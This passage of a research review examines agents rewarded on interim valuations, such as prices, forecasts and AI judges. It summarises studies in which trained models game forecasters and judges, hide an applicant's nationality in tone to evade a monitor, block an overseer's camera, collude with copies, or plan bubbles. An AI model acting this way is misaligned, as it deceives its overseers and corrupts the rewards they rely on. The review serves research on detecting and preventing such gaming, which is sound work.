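Better learning algorithms could remove the flaw. Dou and colleagues argue that speculators might avoid adopting them, because rivals would respond with better algorithms until nobody made much profit. But each speculator would have to give up an immediate advantage for the good of the group, which is hard to sustain for the same reason collusion is.

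Speculators who collude in this way hold back instead of pushing the price, so they aren't manipulating the mark. Their collusion still matters to a principal who uses the price as a mark. If a project's true worth rises from 50 to 60 and informed traders react cautiously, the price might rise only to 55. Until settlement, an agent paid on the mark would then receive only half of what it had earned, and it would have more reason to look for other ways to raise the mark.

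### Speculators that plan ahead

The speculators in that experiment mostly react to what has just happened. A second project by the same researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gives speculators the ability to plan. Its market also includes *positive-feedback investors*, who buy when the price has risen and sell when it has fallen, and traders who want to correct wrong prices but have limited means to do so.

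Suppose good news raises an asset's true value from 50 to 55. The informed speculators buy more than the news justifies, pushing the price to 60. Feedback investors see the rise and buy. The speculators sell to them at around 60, and the price falls back to 55. The speculators can do the same in reverse after bad news. The numbers are illustrative, but Goldstein describes the same sequence, in which speculators amplify a real change in value and then unwind their positions.

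Speculators have trouble creating a bubble together for two reasons. Once the price is far too high, each wants to sell before the others, so the plan tends to break down just before it becomes profitable. And if someone defects early and no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish them. In Dou's simulations, speculators trained with explicit planning modules overcame both problems through more elaborate price-trigger rules, without communicating. When feedback investors were a strong enough force, the speculators created bubbles and profited from them.

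Goldstein notes that basic Q-learning agents did not behave this way. Creating a bubble requires trades that lose money unless later trades go to plan, so an agent that only reacts to recent results is unlikely to learn how. This matters particularly for long-horizon agents, because developers train them to accept early losses for later gains.

The planning speculators profit by selling at the inflated price, and their reward doesn't depend on anyone's valuation. An agent rewarded on a quarterly valuation could gain from the same bubble without selling, as long as the price was high when the valuer recorded it.

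Goldstein argues that simulations are more informative about AI traders than laboratory experiments are about people, because algorithms do not know whether they are in an experiment. That is true of an algorithm that is just a table of expected payoffs, but much less clear for language models, which can reason about who is watching, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to influence a judge that did not exist. Even if an algorithm behaves the same way everywhere, the real market may have faster arbitrageurs and fewer feedback investors than the simulated one.

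### What a live trading benchmark measures

Unlike these simulations, benchmarks for language-model traders test whether a model can make good investment decisions. Many use historical data, which *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) criticises because information can leak into the test. A model trained on text written after the test period may have learned which shares went up. Of the ten earlier financial benchmarks the paper compares, only one used live data.

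Their own benchmark gives the model current prices, recent news and its present holdings, and asks what percentage of its money to put in each asset. One version covers 15 large American companies and the other covers ten popular Polymarket questions. In both, the model can also hold cash, and it can't bet on a share price falling. The value of the portfolio is

v = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …,

where each q is the number of units the model holds and each p is the current market price.

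No order reaches a real market. If a model with $10,000 spends half its money on "yes" contracts at 40 cents each, the program records that the model owns 12,500 contracts. If the price later rises to 44 cents, the program values the contracts at $5,500 and the portfolio at $10,500. Yu and colleagues justify this by choosing heavily traded assets, where a single account's purchases would barely affect the price.

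Twenty-one models from 2024 and 2025 traded for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. All of them made money on shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. On Polymarket, only four made money, and returns ranged from a loss of 58% to a gain of 21%. A model's general ability, as measured by people's preferences between chatbot answers, was almost unrelated to its returns on shares and mildly negatively related to its returns on Polymarket.

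These returns are themselves interim valuations. If a question, such as whether the United States would enter a recession in 2025, was still open on the last day of the test, the benchmark would count the contract at its market price. A model could therefore score well because other traders had come to overestimate the chance of an event, even if the event never happened. But the model could not raise those traders' estimates itself, because it placed no real orders and had nowhere to post messages.

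In this benchmark, λ in the basic price-impact calculation is zero, so a model's trades do not move prices. A model that tried to manipulate the price would get no reward for it and would face the same prices as a model that never tried. A clean record on this benchmark therefore should not change anyone's estimate of whether a model would manipulate a mark that it could move.

Fixed prices can also overstate a trader's returns. In a market where each contract moved the price by 0.002 cents, buying 12,500 contracts would push it from 40 cents to 65. The model would pay far more than 40 cents per contract on average, but a simulation with fixed prices would charge it 40 cents for each. Markets on popular Polymarket questions are probably much deeper, so the error may be small for one modest account.

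The effect on prices could be larger if many models traded at once. On October 13, most of the models switched from "no" to "yes" on whether Russia and Ukraine would agree to a ceasefire in 2025. If each had managed a large real account, their combined purchases could have raised the price that determined all their scores. This would not require any intention to move the price or any information about the other models. Dou and colleagues make the related point that trading firms that build on similar models can end up coordinating simply because they respond to the same information in the same way.

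Yu and colleagues used another language model to label whether each trading explanation mentioned news, past prices or current holdings. A researcher could search the same explanations for plans to influence a price. Such a plan would show that the model had considered manipulation even where it could not work. Finding no plans would be less informative, because a capable model might recognise that its trades have no effect.

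The table compares ways of testing a trading agent.

| Test | Can the agent move the price? | Can other traders respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded prices | No | No |
| Live prices with simulated trades, as in Yu and colleagues | No | No |
| Recorded orders on a simulated exchange, as in Byrd | Yes | Only the simulated traders |
| A fully simulated market, as in Shearer and colleagues | Yes | Yes, within the rules the designer gives them |
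| Real orders from a small account | Hardly | Yes |

Even with real orders, an agent whose account is tiny compared with the market faces nearly the same fixed prices as in a simulation. The test also needs a market thin enough for the agent to move, or an outside stake large enough to make a small movement worthwhile.

Agents' actions do affect marks in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), where sellers with bad reputations return under new identities. A reputation is a rating that buyers use to judge a product before they have tried it. Suppose a new seller starts with a rating of 50 and falls to 20 after customers receive poor goods. The seller can return to 50 by opening a new account, without improving anything. The lower rating was supposed to penalize selling poor goods, and the new identity lets the seller escape most of that penalty. An agent rewarded only for rises in its mark likewise avoids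 the penalty for a fall. However, reputation systems differ from asset prices in many ways, so a model's behavior as a seller is only indirect evidence of how it would behave as a trader.

### An experiment for current models

A direct test would place a language model in a market where trades affect prices and the model gains from moving them. Researchers could have the model run a simulated project whose true value they know, while other traders buy and sell a contract on the project's success. Some of those traders should be people or models that receive separate clues about the project and learn from each settlement. The model would have its own trading account and a reward that rises by w cents for each cent of the contract's price at the end of each quarter.

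The researchers would then vary the stake w at random. A model that trades only on its information should buy the same amount at every stake. Under the basic calculation, a manipulator buys w more contracts than it otherwise would. If each contract moves the price by 0.02 cents, a stake of 50 distorts the price by 1 point and a stake of 250 distorts it by 5. Comparing prices across stakes would separate manipulation from ordinary optimism, because an optimistic model would buy too much at every stake, including zero.

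The size of the stake also determines how many runs the experiment needs. Suppose prices vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point distortion would require about 400 runs with the stake and 400 without. For a 5-point distortion, 16 of each would be enough.

One group of models should receive an explicit instruction to raise the price. If these models fail, finding no manipulation in the other groups could mean that current models lack the skill or that the market is too hard to move. If they succeed and the models without the instruction do not manipulate the price, that would be evidence of restraint, at least in that setting.

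The researchers should also repeat the test before and after training the model on the mark. An untrained model might refrain from manipulation because it has learned that market manipulation is wrong, or because it doesn't come up with the idea. Either restraint could disappear over thousands of practice runs in which inflated marks bring more reward. Højmark and colleagues found that models' deference to graders grew during training, and a similar growth in sensitivity to w would be a clear warning. The researchers could also train another group of models on changes in the mark through settlement, so that inflation brings no net gain. If these models still learned to inflate early marks, the cause would be how they learn rather than the incentive.

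Testing a model in two versions of the market would help show whether it prefers to move prices through trades or through reports. In one version, the model could only trade. In the other, it could also write reports for the traders, and researchers could check each report against the true state of the project. A model that never bought a contract to raise its price might still leave a failed test out of its report.

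The hardest part of the experiment is getting the model to treat the market as real, because a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason alone. The researchers could run part of the experiment on Manifold, where Rasooly and Rozzi ran theirs. But price distortions there can last for weeks, so a model that manipulated a market there would mislead real users. The researchers would have to limit its trades and decide when to step in.

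## What happens when other AI systems' forecasts serve as the training reward?

An agent trained on another AI system's forecasts tends to learn to do what the forecaster overrates. In several 2026 experiments, forecasts or grades rose during training while real results stayed flat or fell. Checking some forecasts against real results helps. Rewarding a second model for raising objections, or rewarding the agent for only one step at a time, can also help, but each remedy leaves part of the problem unsolved. The forecaster may also have interests of its own, because a forecast can change the event it describes.

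### Forecasts in place of experiments

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing a proposal means training a model from scratch, which takes about 45 hours on a high-end chip even for a small model. A typical reinforcement learning run might need 25,600 such tests and cost more than $16 million. So a second language model, GPT-6 Sol, used the results of 100 real experiments to forecast how much each new proposal would help, and these forecasts supplied most of the reward.

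Other projects use or propose similar methods. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) trains a reward model to forecast a research idea's impact, measured by citations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its forecasters as reward models for AI agents.

Lin and colleagues checked the forecasts by actually running some of the agent's proposals. Early in training, the forecaster picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end of an extended run, it did so only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. The forecaster hadn't changed, but the agent had learned to make proposals that the forecaster overrated. For example, the forecaster favored one change to a training recipe that made the resulting model worse. The change appeared in 30% of the agent's proposals for that recipe at first and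 79% later. This can happen without the agent intending to mislead anyone, because ordinary training steers an agent towards whatever its valuer overrates.

To remedy this, the researchers paused training three times, ran the agent's highest-rated proposals, and added the measured results to what the forecaster reads. In the extended run, which had a fourth pause, the forecaster still picked the better proposal 61% of the time at the end. The researchers tested about 100 of the roughly 24,600 proposals the agent made in the main run. The test results made later forecasts more accurate, but the agent kept the reward it had earned from earlier overestimates, so this was not settlement.

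Which proposals the researchers tested also mattered. With the same number of real experiments, testing the agent's top-rated proposals led to an average improvement of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text) on one group of tasks, while testing a random selection led to 10.8. Lin and colleagues think random selection can miss the overrated changes that training is about to reinforce. The forecaster, GPT-6 Sol, averaged 6.5 with its own proposals, so the agent trained on its forecasts did better than the forecaster itself, provided someone kept checking the forecasts.

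### What happens to AI judges

An AI judge that grades answers without knowing the right one is in a similar position to a forecaster. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school maths against fixed judges that never saw the correct answers. In one pairing, the share of the model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% after training, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. With another judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

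Most of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were fluent. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41.

When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained about 5 percentage points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore don't account for all of the missing progress, and the falls in accuracy are better evidence against them than the failures to improve. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less, but even the best ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers it saw.

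Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a larger model that soon became better at maths than its judge. The judge's verdicts became less accurate as training went on. The researchers then added a critic, which argued that each answer was wrong. If the judge's votes gave the answer a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25.

With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer with no true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

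But the critic could also win by exploiting the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors.

A more sophisticated judge does not fully solve the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before grading learned to write adversarial answers, which scored well with a separate, stronger judge and on a widely used benchmark. A developer who checked the training with another AI judge might have concluded that the models had improved.

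### Rewarding one step at a time

The agents in these experiments each had to fool a valuer about a single piece of work. A long-horizon agent could also spend its early steps preparing to fool the valuer later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes the reward for such preparation.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

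r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

Under MONA, it learns to maximise

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the *approval*, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, because the overseer approves of useful early steps. But it learns only the steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

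The main theorem uses Everitt and colleagues' definition of control incentives. When an ordinary agent acts, it can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. This follows from the causal diagram, because under MONA no path leads from a later state or reward to anything the agent is optimising at that moment.

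If the overseer's forecasts are perfect, a MONA agent learns the best policy. If the overseer instead forecasts how well an expert would do from each new state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In practice the forecasts will be less accurate, so Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings where ordinary training goes wrong.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, because the model was no longer rewarded in the first step for making the second step easier.

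In the loan experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance collapsed, while the MONA model's didn't change.

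The third setting was a small grid where an agent pushes blocks into a hole in view of a camera. The camera ends the task after one block, so an agent can score twice by first obstructing the camera's view. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, the ordinary agent did this 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did.

MONA's approval in that comparison came from a perfect overseer, which Heath replaced with simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best version never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals and an agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat.

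### What MONA leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still gains by misleading the overseer about its current action. It can flatter the overseer, for example, or exaggerate how useful a step will be. In the programming task, the model could also cheat within the second step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The developer has to keep steps small enough to judge accurately, which may be difficult when one message to a valuer can change the score.

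MONA also removes the protection that comes from rewarding changes in the mark up to and including settlement. Suppose the approval for each quarter of the four-quarter project is the rise in the mark, and the agent inflates the first mark by 20. An ordinary agent would account for losing that 20 at settlement. A MONA agent wouldn't, because later losses don't affect the training reward for its first-quarter action. It therefore has a strong incentive to inflate the current mark, though none to spend the first quarter preparing to inflate later ones.

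Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it will miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model that already has a different goal might still follow a long deceptive plan.

### When approval comes from outcomes or markets

An overseer may judge an action more accurately if it can see what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, instead of asking a rater whether the application looked good. The approval the agent received then depended on how good that decision was.

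Although the agent was still optimising only one step at a time, it soon learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone. The frozen model was not trained and gained nothing by cooperating. This is the MONA experiment closest to rewarding an agent on interim valuations, because the agent raised its reward by influencing the system whose output determined that reward.

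Farquhar and colleagues expect a prediction market to have a similar weakness when used for oversight. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict that the agent will get a high reward, and bid up the price. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it existed. This can happen without manipulation or mistakes, because the market forecasts the measured result, which rewards the use of nationality. A more accurate market would only reflect the trick in its price more reliably.

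They still include prediction markets among the possible sources of approval, ranking them as less safe than the overseer's own predictions but safer than running the task forward to see what happens.

This advice to keep outcomes out of the approval seems to conflict with the results of Lin and colleagues, whose forecaster became useless without real outcomes. The two cases differ in how far the measured outcome can be trusted. Lin's outcome was a trained model's error on text it hadn't seen, which is hard to fake. The loan outcome was wrong from the start, so forecasting it better made the agent's behaviour worse. A principal should therefore use measured outcomes to correct its forecasters only if it would also reward the agent directly on those outcomes.

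### Recursive forecasting

Forecasters also face a delay problem, because nobody can score a forecast about next year until next year. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a proposal from Redwood Research, suggests scoring each forecast against the next one. The method is meant for AI systems that care only about rewards they will receive soon. If training had graded such a system's long-range answers on how good they looked, it might give careful answers about next week but answers about next year that only look good.

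Suppose a candidate is running in a November election. In August, the developer asks the model to predict the chance of winning it will give the candidate in September. In September, the developer asks the same question about October. In October, the developer asks how likely the candidate is to win. Each answer is scored a month later, the first two against the model's next answer and the last against the result. If the forecasts are 60%, 55% and 70% and the candidate wins, the squared errors are 0.0025, 0.0225 and 0.09.

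We can see why accurate forecasts should earn the most reward by working backwards from October. The October model does best by giving its true probability. Given this, the September model does best by predicting an honest October forecast, which on average will equal the September model's own honest estimate of the result. The same reasoning applies to August. The method closely resembles *temporal difference learning*, a standard way of training value functions by moving each estimate towards the next one, but Arun's aim is to get honest answers from a model that can already forecast well.

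A shared bias can build up along the chain. Arun gives the example of a model that maximises its expected score plus a small bonus for optimistic answers. If the score is the negative squared error and the bonus is 0.04*p*, where *p* is the forecast, the best answer is 2 percentage points higher than an honest prediction of the next forecast. The October forecast is then 2 points too high, the September forecast 4 points and the August forecast 6. With a logarithmic score, the bias grows exponentially, at least while the probabilities are small.

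Arun expects training to correct this, because every biased forecast produces an error that training can penalise. The correction could be slow, because each month's model is only 2 points above its target, even in August when the total error is 6. Ordinary news will often move a forecast by more than 2 points. For events with a probability near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point bias in the October forecasts would require about 4,900 resolved questions.

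The scheme also needs a trustworthy final measurement and a model that believes the developer will score it as promised. If the model expects someone else to control its rewards by the time a question resolves, its best forecast is whatever that party will reward.

Arun warns against using these forecasts to train another agent. Suppose a developer trains an agent to raise the forecast probability that it will pass a safety audit. The agent could learn to tamper with the audit, and an honest forecaster that foresaw this would raise its forecast. As with the prediction market, the forecast would be accurate, but the agent would be rewarded for the wrong thing. Arun's proposal is theoretical, so no experiment shows how quickly this would happen.

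### Paying a model to move a forecast

In Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will think about a question after hearing all the arguments. The developer rewards a second model, the adversary, for changing that forecast, which is the behaviour the other methods try to prevent. The two models take turns until the forecast stops changing. The person then reads the arguments and gives an answer, which the developer uses to train the predictor. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

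If the predictor predicts 30% and an argument moves it to 60%, the adversary earns 30 points. A good predictor will learn to expect that argument and start at 60%. Once it anticipates every argument the adversary could make, the adversary can't earn any more points. The prediction should then reflect what the person would believe after full discussion.

Unlike an agent rewarded according to its own interim valuation, this adversary gets as much reward for lowering the prediction as for raising it. But it must care only about its next reward, because an adversary that planned ahead could hold back evidence, then alternate between releasing evidence for and against, moving the prediction from 30% to 60% and back. It would collect 60 points and leave the prediction where it started.

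Market making finds what would persuade a person, and that may be false. Hubinger suggests letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings to expose lies. Rohin Shah objected in a comment on the proposal that the person's task is also hard. A debate judge only has to decide which side is right about one disputed step, while the person in market making has to reach the correct conclusion from the arguments. If each argument can add only two numbers, checking the sum of 1,024 numbers takes about 10 steps in a debate and about 1,000 in market making.

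*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) prompted language models to play the two roles. The adversary had one sentence to raise or lower the prediction as far as possible "without making up information". A model trained with a reward for the size of the change may stop following that instruction. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained had a similar job, and it exploited the judge until they limited the length of its output.

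### Forecasts that change what they predict

Besides being a target of influence, a valuer that gains from accurate forecasts can have its own reason to influence a project. If it predicts that a project will fail and the principal cuts the budget in response, the project may fail as a result, which would make the forecast look accurate.

People can make a forecast come true by adapting to it. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what an AI system had predicted. The accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted, although the prediction method never changed. Anyone judging the system by its accuracy would have concluded that it was improving.

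Arun describes a more worrying possibility in which several AI developers ask a system whether their rivals will slow down. The system predicts that they won't, so each developer decides that slowing down alone is too risky, and the prediction comes true.

Sometimes no correct forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The table shows how different forecasts would perform.

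| Forecast risk of death | Extra care? | Actual risk | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

A forecaster that wants the best score should say exactly 70%, which denies the patient care.

The hospital can avoid this contradiction by asking for two forecasts, one with care and one without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows more generally that suitable conditional forecasts ensure that a correct answer exists. But the forecaster may still score better by giving a false one. If it honestly forecasts a 20% risk with care and a 90% risk without, the hospital provides care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. If it instead claims that care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds care. The false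 forecast is then never tested, and the correct forecast of 90% has an expected squared error of only 0.09.

The forecaster benefits from predictable results, not from patients dying, and a 90% chance of death is more predictable than a 20% chance. Similarly, a forecaster might steer a principal away from an ambitious project with a 50% chance of success and towards one that will almost certainly fail.

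This incentive affects behaviour only if something rewards the forecaster for its influence. Training on past events doesn't do so directly. Hudson suggests that the problem could arise if a model plans how to improve its score, or if developers keep the forecasters with the best records. The forecaster used by Lin and colleagues received no score, so training gave it no incentive to favour any proposal. But this also meant that its errors remained until the researchers corrected them.

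### Scoring forecasters against each other

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a principal can't fix this problem by choosing a better scoring rule for a single forecaster. In Hudson's restatement, if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the principal will take the action it would choose if it knew the truth.

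In their example, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the principal takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is log(0.5), or about −0.69. If the forecaster says the first action has only a 20% chance, the principal takes the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.56.

Earlier work found ways around the result, but they have serious drawbacks. The principal can reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, but this requires putting a value on every outcome. The principal can also choose at random among all its options, so that any false forecast might be tested, but then it must sometimes take terrible actions.

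Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one

its own score − the average score of the others.

A more predictable outcome now raises every forecaster's score equally, so none gains by steering the principal towards it. The principal considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. If both forecasters tell the hospital that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, either one can do better by reporting the true figure of 20%. The hospital then provides the care, and the honest forecaster has an expected error of 0.16, compared with 0.72 for the other. The honest forecaster therefore gains 0.56, and the other loses the same amount.

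Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action, and that no other form of symmetric score can achieve this. Honest forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by accident. The proof assumes that the forecasters all know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium. It guarantees strict honesty only for forecasts about the action the principal takes, so forecasts about rejected options can still be somewhat wrong.

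Hudson tested the rule with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately rewarded the networks during training for influencing the principal. Under an ordinary score, they became very accurate about whatever action the principal took but less accurate about the others, and the principal's results stopped improving. Under the joint score, accuracy improved across all the actions and the principal did better. Networks that had already learned to manipulate the principal also did so less under the rule. One version compared two slightly different forecasts from the same network, which is some evidence that the forecasters don't need identical beliefs.

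For a long project, the rule leaves the original delay in place, because the principal can't calculate the scores until it has measured the outcome.

### Collusion

Two forecasters can't both gain from the joint score, since their rewards from it always add up to zero. They could still collude if they wanted something else. The agent whose project they are valuing might share its reward with them, or all three might be copies of one model with the same goals. Copies might also reason so similarly that neither abandons a shared lie, even though either would gain by doing so.

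Recursive forecasting gives a model a chance to collude with copies of itself at other times. Suppose the September forecast is 50%, and by October the evidence supports 80%. If the October model honestly forecasts 80%, the September model receives a penalty of 0.09 and the October model has an expected penalty of 0.16. If the October model forecasts 65% instead, its expected penalty rises to about 0.18, but the September model's penalty falls to about 0.02. Their combined penalty drops from 0.25 to about 0.21.

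A model has no reason to make this sacrifice if it optimizes only for its own next reward. If it also optimizes for its earlier copies' rewards, it does have a reason, and its forecasts would then react too slowly to news. An agent rewarded according to those forecasts would get only part of the credit for a real improvement and part of the blame for a failure. Arun is unsure how serious collusion would be in practice, since a model that only answers the same question repeatedly has few ways to shape events. It would have many more if it also worked on the project between forecasts.

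## How can a reward scheme limit the gain from moving valuations?

A principal can remove most of the gain from inflating interim valuations by withholding the reward until it has measured the outcome. If it can't wait that long, it can make the valuations harder to move, or train the agent not to try. Each remedy has drawbacks, usually more delay and risk for the agent or less information for the principal. None of them helps if the agent can falsify the final measurement.

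### Holdbacks and clawbacks

Paying the agent for changes in the mark, up to and including settlement, works only if the principal can collect the final charge. If the agent has spent the money or left, the principal may get nothing back.

A *clawback* is a right to demand money back after paying it. A *holdback* keeps the money out of the agent's reach until settlement. In the running example, suppose the principal holds back a fraction h of each interim payment and can't recover the rest. An agent that inflates the marks by x collects (1 − h)(10 + x) before settlement. It beats the honest total of 10 whenever

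x > 10h/(1 − h).

If the principal holds back half, the agent that inflates by 20 keeps 15. Holding back two thirds removes the gain from inflating by 20, but inflating by 30 is still profitable. A fixed percentage therefore protects only against modest inflation. To protect against inflation of any size, the principal has to hold back everything that depends on the marks and make any earlier payments a fixed salary.

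Releasing all the money on one date would create a new problem, because executives tend to cut investment in quarters when many of their shares vest. *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) proposes a deferred account that releases money gradually. The company puts the manager's expected future pay into the account, partly as shares and partly as cash. If $10 million of pay includes $6 million of shares and the share price halves, the account buys $1.2 million of shares with its cash, restoring the 60% proportion and keeping the manager motivated. If the price rises, the account can sell shares, but the proceeds stay in the account in case the price later falls.

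The manager can withdraw only a certain percentage each year. After the manager leaves, withdrawals continue for as long as the harm from a short-sighted decision could stay hidden. If it could stay hidden for up to a year, a manager who leaves after year three is still exposed to the company's returns in year four.

Pay may also have to become more sensitive to performance over time. Suppose the manager can raise this year's return by 0.95 points by lowering next year's by 1 point, and values next year's pay at 0.90 of this year's. If pay is equally sensitive to returns in both years, the manager gains 0.95 and loses only 0.90. To remove the gain, next year's pay must be at least 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as sensitive as this year's. The shaping formula charges interest on inflated marks for the same reason.

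The extra sensitivity exposes the manager to more luck, so the company has to pay more. Edmans and colleagues argue that gradual release is still better than a clawback, which requires a board decision and is costly to carry out. They support this with theory and a few examples, including Angelo Mozilo, who sold more than $100 million of shares in the mortgage lender Countrywide before it collapsed.

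Their contract is designed to prevent short-termism completely, on the assumption that its harm to a large company far exceeds the extra pay this requires. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* also finds, in its model, that the best contracts defer pay, but that managers still manipulate more in their final years in office.

A holdback for an AI system in training would require the developer to wait for the outcome before training on the run, which gives up the main advantage of using marks. The developer could instead train on the marks immediately and subtract the inflation when the outcome arrives. But by then the model may have changed its behaviour in many other runs, and the developer can fully undo this only by returning to an earlier copy and repeating the training.

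### Averaging prices over time

When a mark is a market price, the agent gains most if the valuer reads the price at a single known moment. Averaging n prices reduces the gain if other traders correct each distortion before the next reading. In the basic price-impact calculation, an agent with stake w then does best by buying w/n contracts before each reading, which distorts the average by λw/n and earns λw²/(2n). With w = 50 and λ = 0.02, averaging five prices cuts the distortion from 1 point to 0.2 and the profit from 25 cents to 5.

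Averaging five readings of the price gives no protection if nobody corrects the price, because a single purchase before the first reading raises all five. Distortions on Manifold lasted for weeks, so a one-day average would have helped little there.

The best evidence for averaging comes from Polymarket, where suspicious late trading in Bitcoin largely disappeared after the five-minute contract began settling on an average price. Simply lengthening the contract to fifteen minutes also seemed to help. Currency markets adopted a longer average after a scandal over the fix, an important daily exchange rate. The fix used prices from the 30 seconds before and after 4 p.m. in London. *Optimal Benchmarks from a Trader's Perspective* (Mitra, 2019) recounts that traders colluded to push prices during this minute, and that their banks paid about $10 billion in fines. The window grew to five minutes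 in 2015. *FX Fixes*, in the trade publication The Full FX, argues that large trades need a longer window still.

Averaging makes the mark out of date. If a project's worth rises from 50 to 60 halfway through the averaging period, the average is 55. An agent rewarded for changes through settlement gets the rest of the reward later, but a principal that uses the mark to set a budget will act on old information.

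### Weighting the trades

Taking an average also requires choosing weights. According to the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), international standards call for basing benchmarks on actual transactions, not merely on bank officials' judgement. But people who profit from the benchmark can make some of those transactions themselves. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) studies how to estimate an asset's fair value from such trades.

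Suppose nine honest traders each buy 10 units at 50, and an agent buys 10 units at 60. If each trade has equal weight, the benchmark is 51. The agent can raise it to about 55.3 by splitting its purchase into ten one-unit trades. If trades are weighted by volume, the benchmark is 51 whether or not the agent splits its purchase. In an earlier working paper, Duffie and Dworczak found that this *volume-weighted average price* is the most accurate unbiased weighted average if the administrator can't detect or deter such splitting.

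Volume weighting gives more influence to an agent that can afford a very large trade. If the agent buys 90 units at 60, the volume-weighted price is 55, while equal weights would still give 51. According to Mitra's summary of the research, an administrator with data on each agent's trades can do better by giving little weight to small trades and nearly equal weight to all large ones.

A benchmark that is hard to move can be harder for honest traders to match. Mutual funds, for example, need to trade close to the benchmark price they charge their customers. If the benchmark gives the morning and afternoon fixed weights of 50% each, an honest trader can match it exactly by buying half in each period. But if people usually trade 100 units in the morning and 300 in the afternoon, a manipulator would concentrate on the morning, when a given purchase moves the price three times as far. Weights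 of 25% and 75% would halve the manipulator's effect on the benchmark. If the weights follow each day's actual volume, however, an honest trader who buys in the morning has to guess how busy the afternoon will be.

Mitra combines fixed weights with volume weights, according to how much the administrator cares about each problem. In simulations, the benchmark prices were almost the same whatever the weights. However, the manipulator in a plotted example had only $100 to spend on an asset that cost $100, so the simulations are weak evidence about a manipulator with more money. The trade-off matters only if someone has to trade at the benchmark. A principal that uses the price only to judge a project can choose whichever weights are hardest to exploit.

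### Combining several valuers

With several valuers, the principal has to decide how to combine their valuations. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) shows that the best method depends on the cost of moving each valuation. A *variable* cost rises with the size of the change, while a *fixed* cost is the same for a change of any size.

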